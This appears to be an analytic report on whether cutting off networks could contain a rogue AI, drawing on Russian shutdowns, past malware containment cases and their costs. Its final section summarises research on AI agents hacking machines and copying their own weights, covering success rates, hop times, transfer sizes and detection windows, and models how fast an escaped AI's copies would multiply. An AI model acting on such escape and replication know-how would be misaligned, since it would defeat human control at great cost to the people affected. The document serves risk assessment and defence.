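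Russia's mobile internet restrictions began as an emergency measure and have become routine. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reported that only 30.5 per cent of mobile sessions in central Russia ran without restrictions in July 2026. By 21 September, 59 regions were reporting restrictions. In October, Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026) described how state companies were adapting. Central Moscow had another planned round of cuts at the end of that month, during two international summits. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) covered an outage on 23 November that also affected home connections, but its cause was unknown.

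Cutting mobile internet could plausibly have spoiled a drone attack like Spider's Web, in which distant pilots needed a live connection, but most long-range drones don't need one. Meduza (2025) explains that they usually fly to fixed coordinates using motion sensors and satellite navigation. When they carry a mobile modem, it mainly sends back flight data that planners use to improve the next raid. Cutting the signal would deny Ukraine that data but might not protect the target.

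People close to the war disagree about whether the cuts reduced drone attacks. The head of a Russian drone company told The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, that drones had stopped hitting their targets. A Ukrainian aviation expert told the same outlet that long-range attacks did not rely on mobile internet. Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian lawyer interviewed in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026), thought the cuts reduced attacks to some extent but noted that the total had still gone up.

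The rising total doesn't settle the question, since Ukraine has also been building more drones. A fair test would compare how often similar drones hit their targets with the network on and with it off. Neither army publishes that data, and simply comparing regions would be misleading because operators cut the network where they expect an attack. In *If Russians launch drones with SIM cards on a large scale*, Oliynyk (2025) reported that Ukraine's General Staff has considered switching off mobile internet during air raids if Russia starts using SIM-equipped drones on a large scale. This suggests that some Ukrainian officers think shutdowns can have military value.

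Russia has also tried a more precise method. Since November 2025, a SIM card that has been abroad or offline for more than 72 hours can use mobile data only for approved websites during a "cooling" period, which lasts 24 hours for returning travellers. Some operators let the owner end the block early by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to show that the user is human. Meduza points out that Ukrainian agents could buy Russian SIM cards and unblock them under the official rules. An AI agent might also be able to solve the CAPTCHA.

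The shutdowns also make people less safe. When Ukrainian drones struck the Kupol plant in Izhevsk in 2025, killing three people and injuring 35, no siren sounded, and the mobile internet shutdown kept residents from seeing warnings on Telegram. Na Svyazi, a Russian digital rights group, argued that the victims could have escaped if they had been warned. The shutdown alone can't be blamed, because no siren sounded either, but each failure made the other worse. The emergency ministry's app is on the approved list, but Darbinyan said its notifications may still fail because they pass through Google systems that are not on the list.

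That last problem would be much bigger in a shutdown against an AI. A government can list the services it wants to spare, but it may not know which other services these depend on until it has cut those off.

### How economists price a shutdown

Analysts usually estimate the cost of a shutdown by multiplying a country's daily output by the share that depends on the internet and by the number of days. In the best-known example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that the blocked services made up 3 to 4 per cent of Egypt's economy and that the country lost $18 million a day, or $90 million over five days. Egypt's economy then produced around $600 million a day, so the OECD's total corresponds to the 3 per cent figure.

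The same calculation gives a far larger figure for a rich country. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day. The digital economy accounted for 10 per cent of output in 2022, according to official statistics. On that basis, a complete shutdown would cost about $8.2 billion a day, or $41 billion if it lasted as long as Egypt's.

Another method gives a tenth of that. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), a study for Facebook, estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate, the United States, with 340 million people, would lose about $800 million a day. Both methods are respectable, so the tenfold gap between their estimates is a good reason not to rely on either.

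The 10 per cent share is probably too low for a long, complete shutdown. It counts what companies earn from digital goods and services but not the output of other businesses that rely on them. A supermarket isn't part of the digital economy, but it may have to close if it can't take cards or order stock. If a fifth of the remaining 90 per cent of American output stopped as well, the loss would rise from $8.2 billion to about $23 billion a day. The OECD's figure for Egypt had a similar gap. CIPESA (2011), an African technology policy group, noted that it covered lost revenue from telecoms and internet services but not the wider damage to online shopping, tourism and call centres. AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reported that the OECD also warned that foreign companies might stay away in future.

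The estimate can be too high for a short shutdown, because people who can't buy a laptop on Tuesday often buy it the following week, and office staff may catch up by staying late. The American figure also includes factories that make computers and network equipment, some of which could keep running for a while. Losses probably don't rise at a steady rate, since a hospital or shop may get through the first day on its stocks and run short a week later.

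Multiplying a daily cost by the length of a shutdown can also count damage that the shutdown didn't cause. *From War to Sovereignty*, by the Georgia Tech internet-monitoring project IODA, cites an estimate of about $40 million a day for Iran's 2026 wartime shutdown. Over 88 days, that comes to $3.5 billion. But Iran was being bombed for part of that time, and some online businesses would have lost customers even with full internet access. The calculation can also miss losses that continue after the shutdown ends. About 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy for their living, and restoring the network doesn't undo the losses of a seller who went bankrupt in the second month.

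Estimates that add up many shutdowns are even less certain. Brookings (2016) put the cost of 81 shutdowns in a year at more than $2.4 billion, but the shutdowns ranged from national cuts to blocks on single apps. None of these estimates includes the cost of also shutting down electricity or private computer networks, which a government might want to do against a rogue AI.

### Health care, payments and emergency calls

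The cost formulas also leave out injuries and deaths. The Independent's *The Kremlin says the internet is turned off to stop drone attacks* reports that during mobile shutdowns in Russia, cash machines and card payments on public transport failed, and mothers could no longer monitor their diabetic children's blood sugar. Many of these children wear a sensor that sends readings to a parent's phone, so without a connection, a parent at work may not see a dangerous drop.

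A shutdown can cut doctors off from specialists even while their own equipment works. In Indian-administered Kashmir, doctors in small clinics used a WhatsApp group to send heart tracings to cardiologists, who told them whether a patient needed urgent treatment. The group stopped working when India cut communications there in August 2019. Doctors could still treat heart attacks, but they had to decide alone or send the patient elsewhere by road.

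The clearest evidence from rich countries comes from accidents. On 8 July 2022 a faulty update at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off more than 12 million customers for most of a day. Debit payments failed across the country, and some people could not get through to 911. In September 2025 a botched upgrade at the Australian company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls over about half a day, and officials linked at least two deaths to it. In both cases the country's other networks still worked, so callers could try a neighbour's phone on a different network. A government shutdown of all networks would remove that option.

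These incidents don't show how many excess deaths the shutdowns caused. A death caused by a late ambulance looks much like any other in the records, and a shutdown also slows record collection. Counting excess deaths would be even harder in Iran, because thousands of people were killed during the January protests, according to SBS (2026), and the longer shutdown coincided with a war. Researchers have much better death counts for power blackouts, which stop medical equipment as well as communications.

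### Why some countries can go dark faster than others

Egypt, Iran and Afghanistan could disconnect quickly because very few organisations linked them to the global internet and all of them obeyed the state. In 2012, Cowie counted the companies that carried traffic across each country's border. Sixty-one countries had only one or two, so a handful of phone calls or a raid on one building might be enough to disconnect them. Thirty-two countries, including the United States and much of western Europe, had more than 40.

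Russia also has many separate networks, and it has not tried to turn them all off at once. Most of its shutdowns go through a few big mobile operators. A 2019 law made internet providers install filtering equipment that the regulator can control centrally, and the authorities tested wider cuts in the North Caucasus before using them in the rest of the country. Iran spent even longer building its central gateway and domestic network. Both countries carried out their recent shutdowns quickly, partly because they had prepared years earlier.

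A country with hundreds of independent networks would have none of that ready unless it had prepared in advance. It would have to reach every operator, convince each one that the order was genuine, and rely on engineers to disconnect equipment they might be using for their own remote access. No such country has deliberately taken itself completely offline, so the 20 minutes in Egypt and the two hours in Iran are not good estimates of how long it would take.

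## Organisations that disconnected their own computers to stop malware

Companies and public bodies can disconnect faster than countries because they own the networks they switch off. Several have done so to stop malware (software written to do harm), and these cases are the closest precedents for a shutdown against an AI. The oldest cases involve worms, a type of malware that spreads without anyone's help.

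### The Morris worm and the missing fix

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the internet mostly linked universities and research laboratories. According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm*, the program collected information about its host machine, the network and the users. It used this information and software flaws to break into other machines, where it copied itself and repeated the process. It destroyed no files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly, and thousands of computers became very slow or unusable.

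Nobody had a plan for responding to the Morris worm, so each site's administrators decided for themselves what to do. Some wiped their machines, and the US Department of Defense unplugged its gateways to the rest of the internet. According to the history *The Morris Worm*, some institutions stayed disconnected for up to a week.

Sites that disconnected in time avoided infection, but they also missed the instructions for stopping the worm. Programmers at Berkeley and Purdue University had worked these out within about 28 hours and published them on mailing lists and newsgroups, which disconnected sites could no longer read. Eric Allman, who wrote the email program that the worm exploited, says in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that this delayed getting everyone running again. A friend of Morris had posted an anonymous message on the first night explaining how to block the worm, but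 it went undelivered for about a day because mail machines on its route were overloaded or switched off.

In 1988, sites that stayed online had to choose between several fixes, with no reliable way to tell which to trust. The problem then was confusion, but an AI that could write software and imitate engineers might deliberately send out false fixes.

The clean-up cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*

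### Slammer and Conficker

The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 spread too fast for organisations to disconnect their computers in time. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000 in total. At its initial rate, it would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. It took longer because its own traffic clogged the networks and it began to run out of new targets.

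Slammer spread so fast because the whole program was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. An infected machine could send copies as quickly as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that human response was ineffective. Network operators relieved the congestion by blocking the worm's traffic over the next few hours, but by then nearly every vulnerable machine was infected. Even a shutdown as fast as Egypt's in 2011, when most internet routes disappeared within 20 minutes, would have come too late. The one defence that worked was having already installed a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

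An AI could not spread quite as Slammer did, because a terabyte of weights is nearly three billion times the size of that worm. But it might first use a small worm to gain access to many machines and move its weights later.

Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart removed it. Conficker, the worm that kept scanning from Egypt during the 2011 shutdown, wrote itself to the disk, so it survived a restart. It had appeared in November 2008, and its makers had built in a way to send it orders. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of internet domain names and tried to contact them, and anyone who had registered one of those names in advance could give the machine instructions.

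The Conficker Working Group, a group of companies and researchers, defeated this by working out the lists itself and registering or blocking the names first. The worm's makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day. According to SecurityWeek, these were spread across 103 national domains, such as India's .in and France's .fr. Many of the bodies that run those domains had no formal relationship with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the world's domain names, and some had to follow local laws that made blocking difficult. The containment effort went on for nearly a year, according to ICANN (2010).

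The effort largely kept the malware's makers from using the infected machines, although machines running later versions could also pass updates directly to one another. Cleaning the machines was much less successful. Dark Reading (2012) reported some 6.5 million infected machines when the group cut off the control system, and 1.7 million at the end of 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten) found nearly a million still infected after six years, long after the makers had abandoned them. It also compared countries and found that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

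The group contained Conficker but never neutralised it, as those terms are used for a rogue AI. This was tolerable because the surviving copies could do little without commands. A million surviving copies of a self-hosted AI agent would be much more dangerous.

### Colonial Pipeline in May 2021

In the three modern cases, organisations were responding to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key.

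Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), its chief executive said that an employee found a ransom note on an office computer just before 5 a.m. on 7 May and told the control room. The supervisor there ordered the whole pipeline to stop. Staff began closing it at about 5:55 and had shut all 5,500 miles by 6:10. The supervisor did not need permission, because the company lets any employee stop work that looks unsafe.

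Nobody had found malware in the computers that control the pipeline. Colonial stopped the fuel in case the malware spread there from the office network, and Blount told senators that even a 1 per cent chance of that would have justified the shutdown. He also said the response had stopped the malware from spreading, but the evidence for that is thin. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), he said that investigators had found no sign of the attackers in the control system and that this gang doesn't usually go after such systems. CNN reported at the time, citing people briefed on the matter, that the company was also worried that it couldn't bill its customers. It is therefore unclear whether the shutdown prevented a disaster or protected a system that nobody was attacking.

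The pipeline began returning to service on the evening of 12 May, nearly five and a half days after the shutdown. It usually carried 100 million gallons a day, so up to 550 million gallons of fuel went undelivered. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, some of them filling plastic bags, and nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran dry. Colonial had kept the pipes under pressure so that it could restart faster. It also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million for a decryption key that worked imperfectly, and in early June it was still restoring seven finance systems.

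### Ireland's health service in May 2021

A week after the Colonial attack, criminals encrypted computers at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public hospitals and clinics. They had been inside its network for eight weeks, since an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. The HSE later commissioned a review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which reconstructed the morning of 14 May almost hour by hour:

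- **01:00** The attackers start the ransomware at the HSE and six hospitals.
- **02:50** Hospitals begin to report that systems are down.
- **04:36** Staff find encrypted servers in the HSE's data centre.
- **05:10** Network specialists decide on a call to cut all connections, inside and out.
- **06:00** The chief executive tells the board.
- **10:00** Staff report that the HSE has begun switching off every system.

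Technical staff therefore made the decision more than four hours after the encryption began, but before the board knew about the attack. Waiting for the national crisis team, which first met at 08:30, would have delayed the decision by more than three hours.

PwC found that disconnecting removed the attackers' access. But the disconnection came too late for much of the network. The Stack reported that the attack affected more than 80 per cent of the HSE's computer systems. The malware could not spread by itself, so the attackers needed a connection to move through the network and install it by hand. The Irish case is therefore a better guide to cutting off an AI agent that depends on a remote model than to stopping a worm like Slammer.

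Two organisations connected to the HSE avoided most of the damage because they acted earlier. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin noticed the intruders on 12 May, reset 4,500 passwords and tightened its firewall. The next day, the Department of Health installed a security tool that blocked most of the ransomware. Beaumont also warned the HSE, whose staff investigated and wrongly concluded that the suspicious activity had started at the hospital.

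#### What happened to patients

The shutdown took clean systems offline along with infected ones. Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General found in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that several hospitals whose own computers were mostly unharmed still had serious problems because they had lost access to national systems. Staff also lost email and networked telephones, so they used mobile phones, fax machines and handwritten notes.

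Emergency departments and ambulances kept running, but 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services. X-ray machines worked, but doctors could not see a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital. Maternity hospitals lost access to patient histories. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, not knowing that the patient had already had the operation.

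Radiotherapy stopped at all five public centres in Ireland. Patients receive radiotherapy in a series of doses, and a gap gives surviving cancer cells time to multiply. *Compensation for radiotherapy treatment interruptions due to a cyberattack* puts the interruption at 12 days. For fast-growing head and neck cancers, specialists usually assume that each missed day lowers the chance of controlling the tumour by about one percentage point, or slightly more, unless doctors compensate. They can partly compensate by changing the later doses. Some patients moved to private hospitals, and *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* describes the private sector as of major importance. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* summarises the cases of five Irish patients whose interrupted treatment put them at greater risk.

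The head of the health service said there was no indication that any patient had died because of the attack, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. This is weak reassurance because PwC found too little data to measure the effect on patients, partly because staff had not finished entering the paper records and partly because Covid-19 was disrupting hospitals at the same time. Any count made in 2021 would also miss later harm, such as a cancer that returned two years later because the patient missed a fortnight of treatment.

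#### Four months of recovery

The HSE refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million, but the criminals released the decryption key about a week after the attack. PwC thought that without the key, recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer, and some data might have been lost for good, because the HSE only copied its backups to offline tape from time to time.

Even with the key, engineers had to clean each system and show that it met security requirements before it could rejoin the network. Hospitals where the attackers had been active reconnected their internal systems first, then a few internet services, and then returned to normal access. The HSE had decrypted 47 per cent of its servers after one month and 94 per cent after two. On 21 September, 130 days after the attack, it had still not restored 12 of its 1,087 applications.

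The HSE spent €51 million responding to the attack in 2021. That figure excludes its own staff's time and the costs of independently run hospitals, and the Comptroller and Auditor General noted that nobody had worked out the full cost. The HSE also expected to need almost €657 million over seven years for better security. Not all of that should count as damage from the attack, since the HSE was still running more than 30,000 computers on an outdated version of Windows and would have had to replace them anyway.

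### Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025

On 2 September 2025, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) announced that the carmaker had responded to an attack by "proactively shutting down our systems". The company did not say who gave the order. It seems to have acted within a day or two, because its British factories had stopped by 1 September.

Restarting took much longer. On 23 September, JLR extended the pause in production to 1 October. Two days later, it said it had restored some systems and was working through a backlog of payments to suppliers. On 7 October, JLR (2025) announced that its engine plant would reopen the next day, with car plants soon to follow. According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, British production stopped for five weeks and JLR did not expect to recover fully until January 2026. Hallam's (2025) *Jaguar cyberattack the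 UK's most expensive to date* reported that the British plants usually make about 1,000 cars a day. At that rate, five working weeks without production would mean roughly 25,000 unbuilt cars.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates cyber incidents, estimated the national loss at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). More than 5,000 organisations lost money. Most of the loss came from cars and parts that JLR and its suppliers did not make. Small suppliers still had to pay wages while they had nobody to sell to, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep money moving through the supply chain.

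The Centre estimated that JLR would bear more than half the total, or at least £950 million, but InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarising a New York Times investigation, puts the company's loss at about $350 million. The two figures probably measure different things, since a model of lost output will give a higher figure than the bills a company has paid.

No public evidence shows whether the shutdown stopped the attack from spreading. The same investigation found that the intruders had been inside JLR's network for months and never demanded a ransom. A group of cybercriminals first claimed responsibility, but The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now believe Russian hackers were behind the attack. If the aim was economic damage, the shutdown may have caused some of the damage the attackers wanted, although leaving everything on could have been worse.

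### Outages without an attacker

Two accidents help to separate the harm caused by losing computers from the damage that attackers do. In both, the electricity stayed on and engineers knew within hours what had gone wrong.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash each time they started. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers, had already failed. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Some staff needed recovery keys to unlock the disks, but the keys were on servers that had also crashed.

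CrowdStrike said about 97 per cent of the affected machines were back within a week. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe, though CrowdStrike disputed their method.

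The Amazon failure of 20 October 2025 was shorter. At Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia, where many companies rent computing, two automated programs interfered with each other and left a blank DNS entry for an important database service. The servers still worked, but other programs could not find the database. Engineers corrected the entry in under three hours, but full service took about 15 hours to return because the system that starts new virtual machines had built up a backlog it could not clear on its own. British bank customers could not log in, the messaging app Signal stopped working for many people, and some home doorbells and alarms failed. The risk modelling company CyberCube estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million.

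This outage suggests that switching off even a few known data centres would be expensive. Amazon lost some services in one region for less than a day. A government trying to stop an AI might have to close several regions at once, for as long as it took to search them.

### Why restarting takes so much longer

| Case | Who decided | Time to disconnect | Did it stop the spread? | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
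| Morris worm, 1988 | Each site's administrators | Hours | Yes, at sites that unplugged in time | Days, up to a week |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A control-room supervisor | About an hour after discovery, 15 minutes of it to close the pipes | Unclear; the controls were probably never infected | Five and a half days for fuel, over a month for some office systems |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Network specialists | About two hours from the first reports to the decision | It shut the attackers out, after most of the damage | 130 days for nearly all applications |
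| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Not public | A day or two at most | Not public | Five weeks to restart, about four months expected for full recovery |

Disconnecting is quick because one instruction applies to every machine, and nobody has to know which of them are infected. Recovery is slower because engineers have to find out where the intruder went, clean or rebuild each machine, and reconnect systems in an order that works. The HSE had no list of its most important medical systems, so its staff could not prioritise restoring them in the first days.

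Some of the delay came from the malware itself, since the HSE would have needed weeks to decrypt its files whether or not it had disconnected. But Colonial's pipeline controls were never encrypted, and the pipeline still stayed shut for about 500 times as long as it took to close. Most of that time went into checking that the systems were safe. CrowdStrike's customers could skip this step because they knew which file was bad and that no attacker was hiding in their systems.

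If JLR had been able to restart after two days, it would have been about 2,000 cars behind and could have made up many of them with overtime. Most of the £1.9 billion cost came from the weeks that followed. Estimates of what a shutdown against a rogue AI would cost should therefore focus more on how long it would take to neutralise the AI before a restart than on how quickly systems can be switched off.

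Recovery after a national shutdown would probably be slower still, because all of these organisations had help from others that were still operating. The Irish army, outside security firms and private hospitals helped the HSE. Tanker drivers carried extra fuel while Colonial's pipeline was shut. If everyone had disconnected at once, the security specialists would have had too many clients and no network for sending them clean copies of software or data.

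Older methods also helped. PwC found that the parts of the Irish health service still using paper records were arguably best able to keep treating patients. Colonial ran a few short stretches of pipeline by hand, but decided that repairing its computers would be quicker than running the whole pipeline that way. Blount told the Senate committee that many of the people who once operated such pipelines manually were retiring or had already gone.

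## How fast an AI could copy itself to new machines

A shutdown can contain an AI only if people finish it before the AI has copied itself to machines they can't find. Until recently, researchers had little to measure. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the separate skills that self-copying requires. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. Since then, researchers have made models spread from machine to machine in laboratories, and a few models have broken into real systems by accident.

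### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published what it believes is the first full demonstration of AI self-replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, its researchers put an AI agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable website on another. They instructed the agent to break into the second machine, copy a model's weights and software to it, and start the copy. Earlier experiments had given the agent access to the second machine. A run counted as a success if the new copy, or replica, answered requests.

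| Model | Whose weights it copied | Runs that produced a working replica |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 0 of 132 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
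| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models run on their makers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so Palisade gave them an open model to copy. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well a strong agent can install a model on someone else's machine. It isn't evidence that Claude could escape. The replicas Claude installed would also spread at Qwen's lower rate.

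The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. Refusals offer little protection against a determined person, who can reword the request or retrain an open model to stop refusing.

Breaking into the target machine was easier than getting a copy running on it. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working replica in only two. Qwen3.6-27B transferred its weights in 27 runs and got the model running in 16 of them. Palisade attributes many of the open models' failures to file transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for their own notes. Better software around the model might fix both problems.

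The researchers also tested whether a replica could repeat the process. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 9 per cent of the time on the second hop and 6 per cent on the third. In a separate demonstration, they rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. It broke into the second machine and started a replica there, which attacked the third, and so on. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, with no human help. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last replica was still working.

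That figure is the best available for the speed of a hop, but it comes from one successful chain. The researchers had also arranged for each replica to find the next target under a name it already had.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

The following month, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, described tests on a larger and more varied network that imitated a company's. Its 33 virtual machines included Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices. The worm they tested used an open model from 2025 to work out a different attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm such as Slammer carries a fixed set of attacks, so the right patch stops it. On three machines with flaws published after the model's training, the AI worm read public descriptions of the flaws and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

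Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each. On average it took control of 23 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20, or 62 per cent of the network. It needed about five days to reach half the machines. Only 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies kept retrying machines where the first attempt had failed.

Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with AI chips. On the others, the worm installed its agent software and relied on a model running elsewhere for reasoning. It could therefore spread to devices far too weak to run a model, but those copies, unlike Palisade's, needed a connection to a model on another machine. If one chip became unavailable, the worm sent its requests to another, so defenders would have to cut off all the chips it was using.

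The worm spread at a steady rate of about three machines a day, without the early acceleration of an epidemic, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. One likely reason it didn't accelerate is that the researchers ran all its reasoning on a fixed pool of chips so they could do many tests at once, which meant a newly infected machine added no computing power. They separately tested whether the worm could run its own model on new machines. Given administrator passwords for machines with real chips, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. They also point out that the shared pool may have made the worm faster than one starting from a single chip would be. The five-day figure could therefore be too high or too low.

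### Television boxes and smart ovens

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months from being able to copy themselves across cheap devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. They expected such a population to double every few days at the fastest, but it would be hard to shut down because it would have no centre.

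The researchers base this on two kinds of test. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that in the other, they split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At that speed, an attack that required 100,000 tokens would take about three days.

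The other test was about copying. GLM-5.2, a much larger open model from China, spread to all eight imitation Android devices on a closed network in four of five trials. It was the only open model tested that completed the whole cycle. But the devices had an entry point that needed no login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the researchers had removed some security steps.

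Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He has a point about self-replication, since the model that did the copying couldn't run on the devices it copied to, and the models that could run there couldn't yet do the copying reliably. Zhou and Freeman address this problem with what they call a rough estimate, that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also acknowledge that the copying results are an upper limit on what would happen with real devices.

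### What the laboratories left out

All these experiments used easy targets. Each Palisade website had one simple flaw and none of the firewalls or intrusion alarms that a real company might have. The websites also stored login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. On the network that Guan and colleagues built, every machine had at least one usable flaw, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software.

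An AI on the open internet would also have to find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips, which Palisade's researchers think would probably be the main bottleneck. Only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have such a chip, although Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips in four years and that most of them could run the worm's model.

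The AI also has to transfer its weights to the new machine. The table compares three model sizes, with transfer times calculated for a fast server connection and for a typical home upload speed.

| Model | Size of weights | Chips needed | Transfer at 1 gigabit a second | Transfer at 20 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the largest open models | About 1 terabyte | About 13 H100s | 2.2 hours | 4.6 days |
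| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 gigabytes | Two H100s | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 to 54 gigabytes, depending on format | One A100 | 4 to 7 minutes | 3 to 6 hours |

The largest models can therefore spread only between well-connected servers with many chips, which are the easiest machines to identify. A smaller model like Qwen3.6-27B could spread to far more machines. Palisade notes that it is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards, so it could copy itself to some gaming computers, although the experiment didn't test any.

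For now, the models that could spread most widely are less capable than the best ones. That gives defenders some protection, but it may not last. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, a leading closed model released that March, and beat an open model more than four times its size. A strong agent could also copy a weaker model and let the copies spread.

A chip that suddenly starts working at full load should be noticeable. So should a 119-gigabyte transfer, though companies that work with AI move files of that size every day, and Palisade's agents used several ways of sending them. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, without anyone suggesting it. Palisade cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, which is long enough for about 270 hops. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out any features for hiding the worm,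 so its visible traces don't show how easily defenders would spot a more careful one.

### An illustrative growth calculation

The number of copies depends heavily on the success rate. Suppose one hop takes 53.7 minutes, the average in Palisade's chain, and each copy has probability *p* of making another on each hop. After *n* hops, one copy has become (1 + *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> copies on average, and a day is long enough for 26.8 hops.

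The lower value of *p* below is 6 per cent, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's rate on the third hop. The higher is 33 per cent, Qwen3.6-27B's rate on its first target. The last column caps the number of suitable machines at 1,000 and assumes that the chance of success falls in proportion to the share already taken. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Time since the first copy | *p* = 6% | *p* = 33% | *p* = 33%, with 1,000 suitable machines |
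|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 24 hours | 5 | 2,100 | 750 |
| 48 hours | 23 | 4.4 million | 1,000 |

At 6 per cent, the number of copies doubles about every 11 hours, and at 33 per cent about every two hours. Both rates are far slower than Slammer's.

The 4.4 million copies in the third column would fill roughly a quarter of all the data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in four years, so the simple formula is no longer realistic by then. With a ceiling, growth follows an S-shaped curve. The ceiling makes no visible difference for the first six hours, cuts the total by almost two thirds after a day, and then stops the growth. Nobody knows the real ceiling, which depends on how many suitable machines the AI could reach and break into. The experiments didn't measure that number.

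The results are also very sensitive to *p*. Sixteen successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 47 per cent. After 24 hours without a ceiling, that range gives about 200 to 30,000 copies. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.6-27B's rate drops to 27 per cent and the total to about 600. *p* could be far below 6 per cent against defended machines that an agent has to find for itself.

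#### Cutting the network after 6 or 24 hours

If a government cuts the network completely at hour 6, there are seven copies to find in the faster case without a ceiling. If the cut comes 18 hours later, perhaps because officials are waiting for a legal order, there are about 2,100. In the slower case, the same delay raises the number from one or two to five, which hardly matters. The government would have to decide how much a quick cut was worth without knowing which case it was in.

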